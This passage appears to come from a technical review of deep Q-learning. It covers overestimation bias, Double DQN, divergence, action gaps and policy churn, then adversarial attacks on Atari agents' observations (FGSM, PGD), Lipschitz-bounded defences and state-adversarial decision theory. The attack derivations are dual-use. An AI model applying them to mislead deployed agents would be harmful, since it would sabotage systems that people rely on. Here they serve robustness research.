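The bias differs from state to state, which can change the agent's decisions. Suppose a left door leads to a room with one possible action, worth 10, whose value the agent knows exactly. A right door leads to a room with four actions, each worth 9.8, which the agent estimates with errors of up to 0.5. On average, the highest estimate in the second room is 9.8 + 0.3 = 10.1. With gamma at 0.99, the targets are 9.9 for the left door and about 10.0 for the right, so the agent learns to go right, even though the correct values are 9.9 for the left and 9.702 for the right.

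Thrun and Schwartz studied the same effect on a path to a goal worth 1. Correct values rise as the agent approaches the goal. If the overestimate at each step is larger than the rise between neighbouring states, a state further from the goal looks better than a nearer one. When the maximum adds c at every step, this happens once gamma exceeds 1/(1 + c), so when gamma is 0.99, a c just above 0.01 is enough. For a path of 60 steps with five actions in each state, they calculated that learning should fail at any gamma if u exceeds about 0.0094. Both results assume that all actions in a state are equally good, which makes the bias as large as possible.

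They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. With their best method of approximating the values, learning failed completely when gamma was 0.98 or higher. In one of the less successful networks, values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no return in this task could exceed 1.

Q-learning can overestimate values even without a neural network. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt tested ordinary Q-learning tables on roulette. The player has 170 possible one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and can also walk away for nothing. After 100,000 updates of every action, with a step size of one over the number of updates, the table valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a step size that shrank more slowly, the values were about $9.60. The bets all share nearly the same error, but walking away ends the game, so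 its value includes no maximum over future bets and stays at zero. Because the table values every bet above zero, an agent that follows it never walks away.

Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two tables and use each experience to update one of them, chosen at random. To update table A, the program finds the action with the highest value in A but uses that action's value from B. An action that A overrates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overrated in B. The method can underestimate values instead. If two actions are worth 10 and 9 and table A picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, the average estimate is 9.8 rather than 10. On roulette, the method converged much faster and showed no significant underestimation.

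His second test was a small grid where each step before the goal brought a reward of −12 or +10 at random. The correct value of the starting state was about 0.36. Double Q-learning ranked the actions better than Q-learning and earned far more reward per step, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was not much closer to 0.36.

More data reduces the part of the bias that comes from random rewards. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that when an agent makes a single choice among k equally good actions, the overestimate after n episodes is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the spread of the rewards. Four times as many episodes would halve this lower bound. Errors that arise because one network must fit many situations may not shrink this way.

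### Measurements on Atari

The Atari games that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used are deterministic, which removes random rewards as a source of error. They trained DQN with its original settings for 200 million frames per game. At regular intervals they ran an evaluation phase of 125,000 steps and averaged the highest Q-value over the states the agent visited. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted return it earned from each state. If the learned values were accurate, the two averages would be equal by the end of training.

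DQN's value estimates ended up too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates began to rise sharply. In Pong, DQN overestimated slightly but still played optimally.

Their correction, Double DQN, adapts the two-table idea without adding a network. DQN already has a second set of weights, the target network's θ⁻. The new target is

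y = r + γ Q(s′, b\*; θ⁻), where b\* is the action with the highest Q(s′,b;θ)

Double DQN picks the action with the current network and takes that action's value from the target network. If the current network gives "up" 0.90 and "down" 0.84, while the target network gives them 0.80 and 0.88, DQN uses 0.88 and Double DQN uses 0.80.

This change alone brought the estimates much closer to the actual returns, and in several games the returns also rose. The table gives scores on the 49 games as percentages of the human score. Wang and colleagues' figures in the previous section differ because they cover 57 games and use different DQN scores.

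| Test | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starts, median | 93.5 | 114.7 |
| Usual starts, mean | 241.1 | 330.3 |
| Starts from human play, median | 47.5 | 88.4 |
| Starts from human play, mean | 122.0 | 273.1 |

With Double DQN, the score on Road Runner rose from 233 to 617 per cent. Scores on some other games fell, including Centipede, which dropped from 63 to 21 per cent. In scores from the usual starts, Double DQN did better on 30 games, worse on 18 and tied on one. In games like Asterix, overestimation had evidently ranked the actions wrongly as well as inflating their values, but reducing the inflation did not guarantee better play.

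The measurement averages the highest action value in each state and ignores the others, so it covers only the level of the values and gives no information about the action gap. A network could do perfectly on this test and still assign almost equal values to its two best actions.

Double DQN also leaves some of the bias. Its target network is an older copy of the current network, so the two share many errors. Immediately after each copy they are identical, and the target is the same as in ordinary DQN. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore returns to two separately learned Q-functions, each of which supplies values for the other's targets. This method overestimated less than Double DQN and performed better overall on 57 Atari games.

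### When the values run away

Overestimation eventually settles, but values can also grow without limit, even when the update takes no maximum over actions. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain this with an older example. State 1 leads to state 2, and all rewards are zero, so both values should be zero. Both estimates depend on a single weight w, with w as the estimate for state 1 and 2w for state 2.

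If training corrects only state 1, the target is γ × 2w and the error is (2γ − 1)w. With γ at 0.99, the error is 0.98w, so the update increases w. But this raises the target by nearly twice as much as the estimate, which makes the next error larger. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8 per cent per update and more than 11,000-fold in a hundred updates.

Three ingredients combine here, and removing any one of them stops the growth in this example:

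- Function approximation, because one weight sets both values. With a table, correcting state 1 would leave state 2 alone.
- Bootstrapping, which means computing a target from the current estimates. The actual return is zero and would pull w down.
- Off-policy data, meaning experience in different proportions from those the agent's policy would produce. An agent that follows the policy updates state 2 several times for each update of state 1, and those corrections bring w back to zero.

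Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the problem arises because bootstrapping methods usually do not minimise any fixed quantity, so an update is not guaranteed to bring the weights closer to a solution. With neural networks, removing the off-policy data does not always prevent divergence, and *Learning to Play* cites an example. DQN has all three ingredients, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists divergence as one of DQN's risks.

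To see how often this happens, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, three times each, for about 20 million frames. With clipped rewards and a gamma of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100 in absolute value. They counted the runs in which an estimate exceeded this limit, which they call soft divergence.

No run diverged without limit. Estimates often shot past a million and then came back below 100. Soft divergence occurred in 61 per cent of runs that used plain Q-learning targets with no target network, but in only about 10 per cent of runs with Double DQN targets. The rates for the plain targets depended on the other settings:

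| Setting, with plain Q-learning targets | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| One real reward before the estimate | 94% |
| Ten real rewards before the estimate | 21% |
| Small network | 53% |
| Larger network | 67% |
| Uniform sampling from the replay buffer | 52% |
| Strong preference for experiences with large errors | 77% |

Those results fit the theory, because using more real rewards in each target reduces bootstrapping, and sampling by error makes the data more off-policy. Larger networks were not more stable, although the researchers had expected them to be.

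Runs with impossible values usually scored worse. But some had values around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, so van Hasselt and colleagues infer that these networks ranked the actions roughly correctly. The best combination of settings in the study even used plain Q-learning targets, with ten real rewards in each. The threshold of 100 also misses smaller overestimates. A Pong network that valued every position at 50 would fall below it, although it could never earn close to that.

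### Widening the action gap

Correcting the level leaves the gaps between actions as narrow as the Bellman equation makes them. Besides the "consistent" equation described earlier, Bellemare and colleagues tested a more general method, advantage learning, which subtracts a penalty from each target:

new target = usual target − α [ max_b Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) ]

Here α is a constant between 0 and 1. The greedy action has no penalty, and every other action loses α times the difference between the highest current value and its own. In cell A of the corridor, with gamma at 0.99 and α at 0.9, the value of moving right stays at 9.9, while the value of moving left converges to 8.91 instead of 9.801. The gap between them grows tenfold, from 0.099 to 0.99. During learning, the method may penalize the action that is actually best, but Bellemare and colleagues proved that it still ends with an optimal policy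 if the values are stored exactly.

They trained DQN with this rule on versions of 60 Atari games that ignored the agent's chosen action on a quarter of frames and repeated the previous one. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one. On a recorded episode of Space Invaders, its action gaps were much larger than DQN's, and its values were lower and more realistic. They suggest that both effects have the same cause, because the bias from taking a maximum is strongest when the Q-values are close together.

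In another experiment, a program had to balance and steer a simulated bicycle. It stored values only at the points of a coarse grid and interpolated between them, and the bicycle spent most of its time far from any grid point. The consistent equation, which lowers the values of inferior actions at the grid points, produced much better steering between them. Wider gaps thus helped in situations for which the program had stored no value. However, those situations were not chosen to mislead the program, and a wider gap does not protect against a disturbance that moves the outputs by a correspondingly larger amount.

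### How often one update changes the greedy action

Errors in how the network ranks actions are harder to measure than errors in the level of its values, because nobody knows the correct ranking in most Atari positions. Researchers can still measure how stable the network's own ranking is. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the current network with a copy exactly one update older and counted how often their greedy actions differed on observations from the replay buffer.

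A single update, computed from 32 experiences, changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states for a Double DQN agent and about 6 per cent for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. At a rate of 10 per cent, the greedy action in the average state would change a million times over ten million updates. More than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, were asked how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in a tenth of all states, and their median answer was 1,000.

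They then tested several explanations. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data, and also when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns, so neither shifting data nor bootstrapping is the main cause. It fell sharply when they froze enough of the network that the part still learning was linear. Advantage learning also reduced it substantially. Across games, training runs and stages of learning, churn was lower when average gaps were larger. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn most likely comes from noisy updates to a deep network in which every update can affect every state.

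On Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal. Many of these changes are harmless because the choice makes no difference in that state or because two routes lead to the same place. Some churn is useful during training. In many games, agents that took no random actions after an initial phase still learned well, because the changing policy made them try different moves. When the researchers also removed most of the churn, learning often collapsed. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how changes in the values and the policy reinforce each other, and reports better learning from a method that reduces both.

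Churn is the closest of these measurements to the problem of altered inputs, since it shows that a routine disturbance can reorder the actions in a sizeable share of states. But churn comes from changes in the weights while the picture stays the same. A finished agent has fixed weights and so no churn, yet an attacker can still alter what it sees. Pong agents also kept winning while their greedy actions changed constantly, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent lost every point once they altered its input by one grey level. Training noise isn't aimed at lowering the score, as an attacker's changes can be.

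The comparisons with actual returns are less relevant to altered screens, because they use only unaltered screens that the agent reached by playing. Q-values that are accurate on those screens can still be inaccurate on others. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver illustrated this by fitting curves to the exact values of ten actions at a handful of states. A curve flexible enough to pass through every sample was further from the true values between the sampled states than a stiffer curve that missed some samples. Those in-between states lay in gaps in the data, whereas an altered Pong frame is very close to a familiar one. How much the Q-values can change over such a short distance depends on how steeply the network's outputs change with its input.

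## How a small input change reorders the Q-values

An attacker changes an agent's decision by making another action's Q-value exceed the greedy action's. Only the difference between the two values matters, so let D(s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), where a is the greedy action for the unaltered observation s and b is another action. D is positive before the attack, and it equals the action gap if b is the second-best action. The agent stops choosing a once D falls below zero for any b.

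### The worst change within a budget

An Atari observation is a list of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. If the attacker adds a small change δ to the list, calculus gives approximately

D(s + δ) ≈ D(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of D with respect to input pixel i, meaning how fast D rises as that pixel's value increases. It is computed with the network's weights held fixed, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights.

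The budget lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The terms do not affect one another, so the attacker can make each as negative as possible by darkening a pixel by ε where its gradient is positive and brightening it by ε where its gradient is negative. Every input then lowers D by ε times the absolute value of its gradient:

largest fall in D = ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Suppose every gradient has an absolute value of 0.01 and the budget is 1/255. Changing one pixel moves D by only about 0.00004, but changing all 28,224 together moves it by 28,224 × 0.01/255, or about 1.11.

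If a separate coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down by the same 1/255, most of the contributions cancel. The variances of independent terms add, so the total has a standard deviation of √28,224 × 0.01/255, or about 0.0066. The attacker's shift is 168 times larger, although both altered pictures differ from the original by one grey level at every pixel.

The corridor has no screen, but its action gaps give a sense of scale:

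| Action gap in the corridor | Worst change of 1.11 | Gap in standard deviations of the random change |
|---|---|---|
| Cell B, γ = 0.9: 1.9 | Choice stays | 288 |
| Cell A, γ = 0.9: 0.9 | Choice flips | 137 |
| Cell B, γ = 0.99: 0.199 | Choice flips | 30 |
| Cell A, γ = 0.99: 0.099 | Choice flips | 15 |

With these gradients, a change of an eleventh of a grey level would be enough to close the gap of 0.099, while random noise of a full grey level would almost never close it.

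The figure of 0.01 is invented. Real gradients differ from pixel to pixel, which lowers the ratio from its maximum of 168, the square root of the number of inputs. If only 100 pixels influenced D, all equally, the ratio would be 10. If about half the gradients are positive and half negative, brightening the whole frame by one grey level barely changes D, because the contributions cancel. A network can therefore be very sensitive to one particular pattern of changes and still be little affected by noise and changes in lighting.

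With more than two actions, the easiest one to promote may not be the second best. Suppose the second-best action's Q-value is 0.1 below the best action's, and the absolute gradients of that gap sum to 100. For the third-best action, the gap is 0.3 and the sum is 600. Promoting the third-best action then takes a budget of 0.0005, half the 0.001 needed for the second-best.

This argument relies on D being nearly linear in the pixels for changes within the budget. A deep Q-network is piecewise linear because each hidden unit passes on either a weighted sum or zero. The outputs are exactly linear in the pixels until some unit switches between the two. Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often learn surprisingly large linear pieces.

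### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) turns this calculation into an attack. The attacker chooses a cost J that rises as the network's output gets worse, computes its gradient with respect to the input, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the cost:

ŝ = s + ε sign(∇J(s))

The sign function replaces each gradient with +1 or −1. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so an attacker can repeat it on every frame of a game.

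For an image classifier, J is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A deep Q-network has no correct label and outputs no probabilities. Huang and colleagues replaced the label with a well-trained agent's greedy action, which they assumed was the right one. The missing probabilities were harder to replace. A greedy policy can be treated as a probability distribution that gives 1 to the action with the highest Q-value and 0 to the rest, but its gradient is zero for almost every input, because a tiny change to the picture usually shifts the Q-values without changing their order. At the few inputs where two actions tie for the highest Q-value, the probabilities jump and have no gradient.

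Huang and colleagues therefore applied a softmax to the Q-values when computing the attack, while the agent itself went on choosing greedily. With p(b) for the softmax probability of action b, the cost and its gradient are

J(s) = −log p(a) = log Σ_b e^Q(s,b) − Q(s,a)

∇J(s) = Σ_{b≠a} p(b) [∇Q(s,b) − ∇Q(s,a)]

With two actions, the gradient of J is the gradient of D multiplied by −p(b). The sign function discards the factor p(b), so FGSM produces exactly the worst change derived above. With more actions, FGSM follows a blend of all the differences, weighted toward the actions with the highest Q-values, so it may miss the action that would be easiest to promote.

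Huang and colleagues applied the softmax directly to the Q-values. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first divides them by a number T, the temperature. As T falls, the loss approaches 1/T times the gap between the Q-values of the best action and the originally chosen action on the altered picture. An attacker wants to increase this gap. But a very low temperature makes the gradient flat again. With a gap of 0.099 on the unaltered picture and a T of 0.001, p(b) is about 10⁻⁴³ there, which a computer may round to zero.

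The same linear reasoning gives the best attack under other norms. Under the 2-norm, the attacker changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Under the 1-norm, the attacker uses the whole budget on the pixels with the largest gradients. Huang and colleagues gave each attack as much total change as FGSM uses when it moves every pixel by ε. With these budgets, the three attacks would lower D by the same amount if all gradients were equal, but when the gradients are unequal, the 1-norm attack gains most from the few influential pixels. This fits their finding that the 1-norm attack did the most damage at a given ε.

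### Projected gradient descent

FGSM looks at the gradient only once, at the unaltered picture. If a hidden unit switches on partway through the change, the gradient may no longer point the right way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

ŝ ← clip( ŝ + β sign(∇J(ŝ)) )

Here β is the step size. Clipping, the "projection" in the method's name, moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range.

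A made-up example with two inputs shows the difference. Let x and y be the changes to the inputs, with a budget of 0.1 for each, and let

D = 0.09 − x − 0.1y + 3 max(0, y − 0.02)

The last term is a unit that stays off until y exceeds 0.02. At the start, D falls as either input rises, so FGSM raises both by 0.1. This switches the unit on and D rises to 0.22, which makes the original choice more secure. PGD with steps of 0.025 also begins by raising both, but raising y further would then increase D, so it moves y back. After four steps, x is 0.1, y is 0, and D is −0.01, so the choice has flipped.

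If PGD fails, an effective change may still exist. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures in two ways. Some learned from labels by the usual cross-entropy loss. Others treated the label as an action, received a reward for a correct guess, and learned by a policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more probable. Under PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ordinary classifier was 5 per cent accurate and the reward-trained one 56 per cent. But pictures altered to fool the ordinary classifier also fooled the reward-trained one. The reward-trained classifier's gradients were smaller and changed direction erratically, so PGD had trouble finding the harmful changes. These networks learned action probabilities rather than Q-values,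 but the same caution applies to any agent judged robust because a gradient attack failed.

### A limit that no attack can pass

To rule out every attack within a budget, one needs an upper limit on how fast D can change. D has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two observations,

|D(s) − D(ŝ)| ≤ L ‖s − ŝ‖

If the attacker changes the observation by less than D(s)/L, D falls by less than D(s) and stays above zero. If L bounds how fast the difference between the greedy action's Q-value and every other action's can change, then no change smaller than the action gap divided by L can alter which action the network chooses. This holds however the attacker searches for the change.

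When the budget limits the change per pixel, L is the largest sum of absolute gradients at any input. If D were linear with the gradients in the example, L would be 282.24, and a gap of 0.099 would guarantee safety up to a change of 0.00035 per pixel, which is exactly the budget at which the attack succeeds. For a real network, the guaranteed budget is smaller than necessary because L must cover the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, even if the slope near the current observation is gentle.

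The guarantee depends on the ratio of the gap to L. Rescaling the rewards cannot improve it, because the gap and L change by the same factor. A designer has to increase the gap relative to L, either by widening the gap or by making the function less steep.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) proves that the change an agent can safely withstand at each step grows with the gap between its two highest Q-values, measured on observations with random noise added. To widen this gap, it adds a penalty for narrow gaps to the training loss. But a wide gap can conflict with accurate values. In cell A with gamma at 0.99, the correct gap is 0.099, so a training rule that requires a gap of 1 there can be satisfied only if at least one of the values is wrong. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) raises this objection to the robust training method of Zhang and colleagues, which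 requires a gap of 1, and reports that the resulting agent consistently overestimated its values during an episode of Freeway. The paper's own method requires a gap of half the existing difference between the two Q-values.

Flattening the function seems more promising, because playing the games well does not require steep slopes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, observe that the true state and the altered observation typically have the same best action. In Pong, the best move depends on where the ball is, and moving the ball changes some pixels by far more than one grey level (1/255). A network could in principle distinguish the ball's positions without reacting strongly to changes of one grey level.

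### Networks with a built-in limit

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Spectral normalisation is a common way to control this product. It divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input, measured in the 2-norm.

Spectral normalisation can even improve play. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) applied it to a single layer of Categorical DQN, a variant that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of their average, and raised its Atari performance to the level of Rainbow. They trace most of the benefit to how normalisation alters the weight updates. Because the rest of the network is unconstrained, this does not guarantee that a small input change will have only a small effect on the output.

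Limiting the whole network has reduced performance more. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested policy networks on Pong and on swinging a pendulum upright. Networks with smaller Lipschitz limits withstood random noise and deliberate attacks better than unconstrained ones, but spectral normalisation severely reduced performance on unaltered observations. Barbara and colleagues call the method too conservative. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can overstate the slope of the whole network. If one layer halves x and keeps y, and the next keeps x and halves y, each has a constant of 1, and so does their product. Together, however, the layers halve both x and y, so the network has only half the slope that the limit allows. A newer design, the Sandwich layer, lets networks get closer to the limit, and with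 it Barbara and colleagues improved robustness without losing performance on unaltered observations.

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, went further and replaced the network's units. Each unit in their network, SortRL, adds a constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and adds them up with fixed weights that shrink down the list and total no more than 1. An ordinary unit adds up its inputs' contributions, so thousands of tiny changes can accumulate. A SortRL unit works more like an average, so if no input changes by more than 1/255, neither does its output. Each output of the whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Two outputs can move toward each other by up to twice the input change, so the chosen action stays the same as long as every input changes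 by less than half the gap between the top two outputs. For changes of up to 1/255, a gap just above 2/255, or about 0.008, is enough.

These outputs rank the actions but don't estimate how much reward will follow, so they are no longer Q-values. With pixels between 0 and 1 and a constant of 1, an output can differ by at most 1 between any two pictures, whereas the original DQN's estimates in Breakout rose from 17 to 23 within one game. SortRL also has to correct each layer's average output, which is hard to estimate while an agent is learning, because its data keep shifting. Nie and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary agent, a DQN in the Atari games, and record 100,000 observations with the actions it chose. SortRL then learns to copy those actions and to widen its margins where it already agrees with the first agent.

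Without an attack, SortRL scored within 1 per cent of its teacher on Freeway, Road Runner, Pong and Bank Heist. In each of these games, Nie and colleagues also proved that more than 99.6 per cent of its decisions would stay the same under any input change of up to 1/255. On two simpler control tasks, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, SortRL did slightly worse than its teacher without an attack. Nie and colleagues suggest that training for wide margins may have smoothed away distinctions that the tasks require. The proof covers only whether the action stays the same, so it can apply equally to a bad choice that SortRL copied from its teacher.

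### Many inputs or narrow gaps?

This calculation combines two explanations of DQN's fragility. The first is that the network is nearly linear and has many inputs, so tiny changes add up, as they would in any image classifier. The second is peculiar to learning values: correct Q-values for neighbouring actions are close together. The first concerns the sum of absolute gradients, and the second concerns the gap between Q-values. Fragility depends on the ratio of the gap to the sum, so evidence about only one of them does little to explain it.

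A small input change won't necessarily reorder two actions whose Q-values are close. Wang and colleagues computed the input gradients of a dueling network playing the driving game Enduro. The advantage stream responded strongly to the image when a car was immediately in front, but little when no car was ahead and steering hardly mattered. These are two frames from one game, but they show that the advantage stream's sensitivity to the input can shrink along with the gap between Q-values.

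Narrow gaps between Q-values explain why a choice is easy to flip better than they explain the damage that follows. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) claims that attacks work better in states where the Q-values vary little. But if those values are accurate, a single wrong action in such a state reduces the expected return only slightly. To make a Pong agent lose every point, an attacker must either cause many such mistakes or flip a choice where the gap is wide, which requires Q-values that change steeply with the input.

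Comparisons between training methods give some support to the idea that narrow gaps between Q-values make deep Q-networks easier to mislead. Huang and colleagues used the same network design for all three of their algorithms and found the deep Q-networks more susceptible than the policy networks. In Nie and colleagues' tests on Pong, DQN lost every point when the input changes were limited to 3/255, while a policy network trained with A3C still won every point. At 5/255, the policy network's performance collapsed too. The gap explanation predicts the policy network's greater tolerance, because a policy network is free to separate its outputs widely. Its failure at 5/255 suggests that something common to both kinds of network also contributes. However, the algorithms also differ in the situations they are trained on, and neither comparison measured how steeply the networks' outputs change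 with the input.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) argues for the gap explanation. Cross-entropy training pushes a classifier's output for the correct label above the others, but training on the Bellman error does not specifically push a Q-network's action values apart. If the two networks have similar Lipschitz constants, a smaller perturbation budget should therefore be enough to change the Q-network's top choice. To test this, the researchers ran the same 100-step PGD attack on a Pong DQN and on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a similar architecture, each time trying to force a randomly chosen output. With a budget of 0.005, a little over one grey level, the attack succeeded every time on the DQN and 15 per cent of the time on the classifier.

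The number of inputs could account for much of this large difference. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, while the usual Atari observation has 28,224. With equal gradients per input, the same perturbation budget would shift the DQN's outputs about nine times as far. The Lipschitz constants were also only assumed to be similar. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also cites the small size of the networks common in reinforcement learning as a cause, but that cannot explain a difference between two networks of similar design.

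A cleaner test would change only the loss and keep the pictures, decisions and architecture the same. Researchers could train a DQN on Pong, record its observations and greedy actions, and train a second network with the same architecture to reproduce those actions using cross-entropy. They would then measure the action gap and the sum of absolute gradients in both networks for each observation. If flipping the copy's action took a much larger budget because its gaps were wider relative to its gradients, the cause would be learning values. If both networks' actions flipped at about the same budget, the cause would be the network and its many inputs. Nie and colleagues' copying procedure is close to this test, but it changed the architecture along with the loss. Zou and colleagues kept the architecture and pictures fixed, but neither of their two losses was the Bellman error.

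## Theory of decisions made on altered observations

An episode of Pong contains thousands of decisions, and each one affects the situations that follow. An attacker can therefore steer the agent over many steps into a position where one more mistake loses a point. To study such attacks, Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). Their results suggested that robustness might conflict with playing well, though later researchers have disputed this.

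### Adding an adversary to the decision process

An SA-MDP is an ordinary decision process with an adversary added. In each true state s, the adversary chooses an observation ŝ from B(s), the set of observations it can show in that state. For Atari games, B(s) usually contains every image within the perturbation budget of the real one. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the reward and the next state depend on s.

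Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary always shows the same observation in the same state. This is a reasonable assumption for gradient attacks on a trained network, because the weights no longer change.

Older models do not cover observations altered by an adversary. In a partially observable decision process, the agent receives imperfect observations, but their errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas an adversary chooses errors based on the policy it is attacking. A robust decision process covers worst-case changes in how the environment responds, such as when a robot is heavier than expected, but the agent still sees the true state.

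### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

Once training has ended, the policy π is fixed. Let Ṽ(s) be the expected return from state s when the adversary does as much damage as it can. Zhang and colleagues prove that Ṽ satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ in B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) E[ r + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees ŝ. The equation for Q\* contains a maximum because the agent picks the best action, and this equation contains a minimum because the adversary picks the observation worst for the agent.

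The adversary in effect faces an ordinary decision process. Its actions are the observations it can show, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the agent is part of its environment. There is therefore always a strongest adversary that needs no randomness, and an attacker could train one by reinforcement learning. As with Q\*, repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation converges to its solution.

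For a deep Q-network, the sum contains only the greedy action for ŝ, so the adversary in effect chooses among the actions that the allowed pictures can trigger. If all the allowed pictures trigger the same action, the adversary cannot change what the agent does in that state. If it can trigger any action in any state, it can make the agent play as badly as possible.

An exact solution is possible only for small problems. If each of the 28,224 inputs can be raised by one grey level, lowered by one or left unchanged, a single state has more than 10 to the power of 13,000 possible pictures. Experimenters therefore use attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which look for a picture that changes the current action, whether or not the new action does lasting harm. The strongest adversary would reduce the average return at least as much as these attacks do.

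### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and 1 for each step it stays in state 2 or 3. Everything else earns nothing, and gamma is 0.99. (The paper's printed list of transitions for states 2 and 3 contradicts its own results, which fit the version given here.)

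Without an attack, the best policy is to move in state 1 and stay in the other two. It earns 1 at every step, so each state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

If the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one, it shows state 2 whenever the agent is in state 1, so the agent stays there and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3 it shows state 1, so the agent moves on and also earns nothing. The best ordinary policy therefore has value 0 in every state.

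Altered observations cannot mislead a policy that ignores them. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step, it has an even chance of earning 1 in every state, so every state is worth 50 with or without an attack. The table gives the values under the strongest adversary. Zhang and colleagues worked out the first four rows, and the last two follow from the same equation.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
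|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay 90% of the time | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay 99% of the time | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one in every state. Zhang and colleagues used this example to prove that this can fail in an SA-MDP. There are eight deterministic policies. Six of them respond differently to different observations, which lets the adversary choose the action, so they earn nothing. The other two always stay or always move, and each is worse than the coin toss in at least one state. This matters for deep Q-networks because a greedy policy is deterministic, so it cannot stay 90 per cent of the time.

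Their next theorem is that an optimal robust policy may not exist, even among random policies. Such a policy would have to do best in every state against its own strongest adversary. In the example, it would need to be worth 100 in states 2 and 3, like the policy that always stays. To earn 1 at every step there, it must stay whatever it sees, but then it also stays in state 1 and earns nothing. Similarly, raising the probability of staying from 90 to 99 per cent raises the policy's value in states 2 and 3 but lowers it in state 1.

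An ordinary agent can choose separately for each state, so improving one choice never forces a worse one elsewhere. When an adversary alters the agent's observations, its response to one observation may apply in several true states that need different actions. This difficulty is specific to altered observations. If the adversary disturbs the agent's action instead, the agent still knows which state it is in. For that case, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeatedly evaluating and improving the policy leads to an optimal one.

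The theorem depends on requiring the best result from every state at once. If every episode started in state 1, the first column of the table would be enough to rank the policies. Zhang and colleagues also suggest allowing policies that depend on the past, which would remove nearly all the difficulty here. The agent could stay once and check its reward. If it received 1, it would know it was in state 2 or 3 and should keep staying, and if it received nothing, it would know it was in state 1 and should move once, then stay. This policy is worth 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others, whatever the adversary shows. A standard deep Q-network cannot do this, because it receives no reward as input and its only memory is the last four pictures, all of which an attacker can alter.

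### How much value can an attack destroy?

Even if no policy is best everywhere, a limit on the damage would be useful. Zhang and colleagues derived one from how far the agent's action probabilities can shift. They measure the shift by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities:

D(s,ŝ) = ½ Σ_a |π(a|s) − π(a|ŝ)|

It is 0 when the probabilities are the same and 1 when the two observations never lead to the same action. With V(s) for the policy's value without an attack, the theorem is

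max_s [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] R max_{s,ŝ} D(s,ŝ)

where R is the largest absolute reward and the last maximum covers every state and every observation allowed there.

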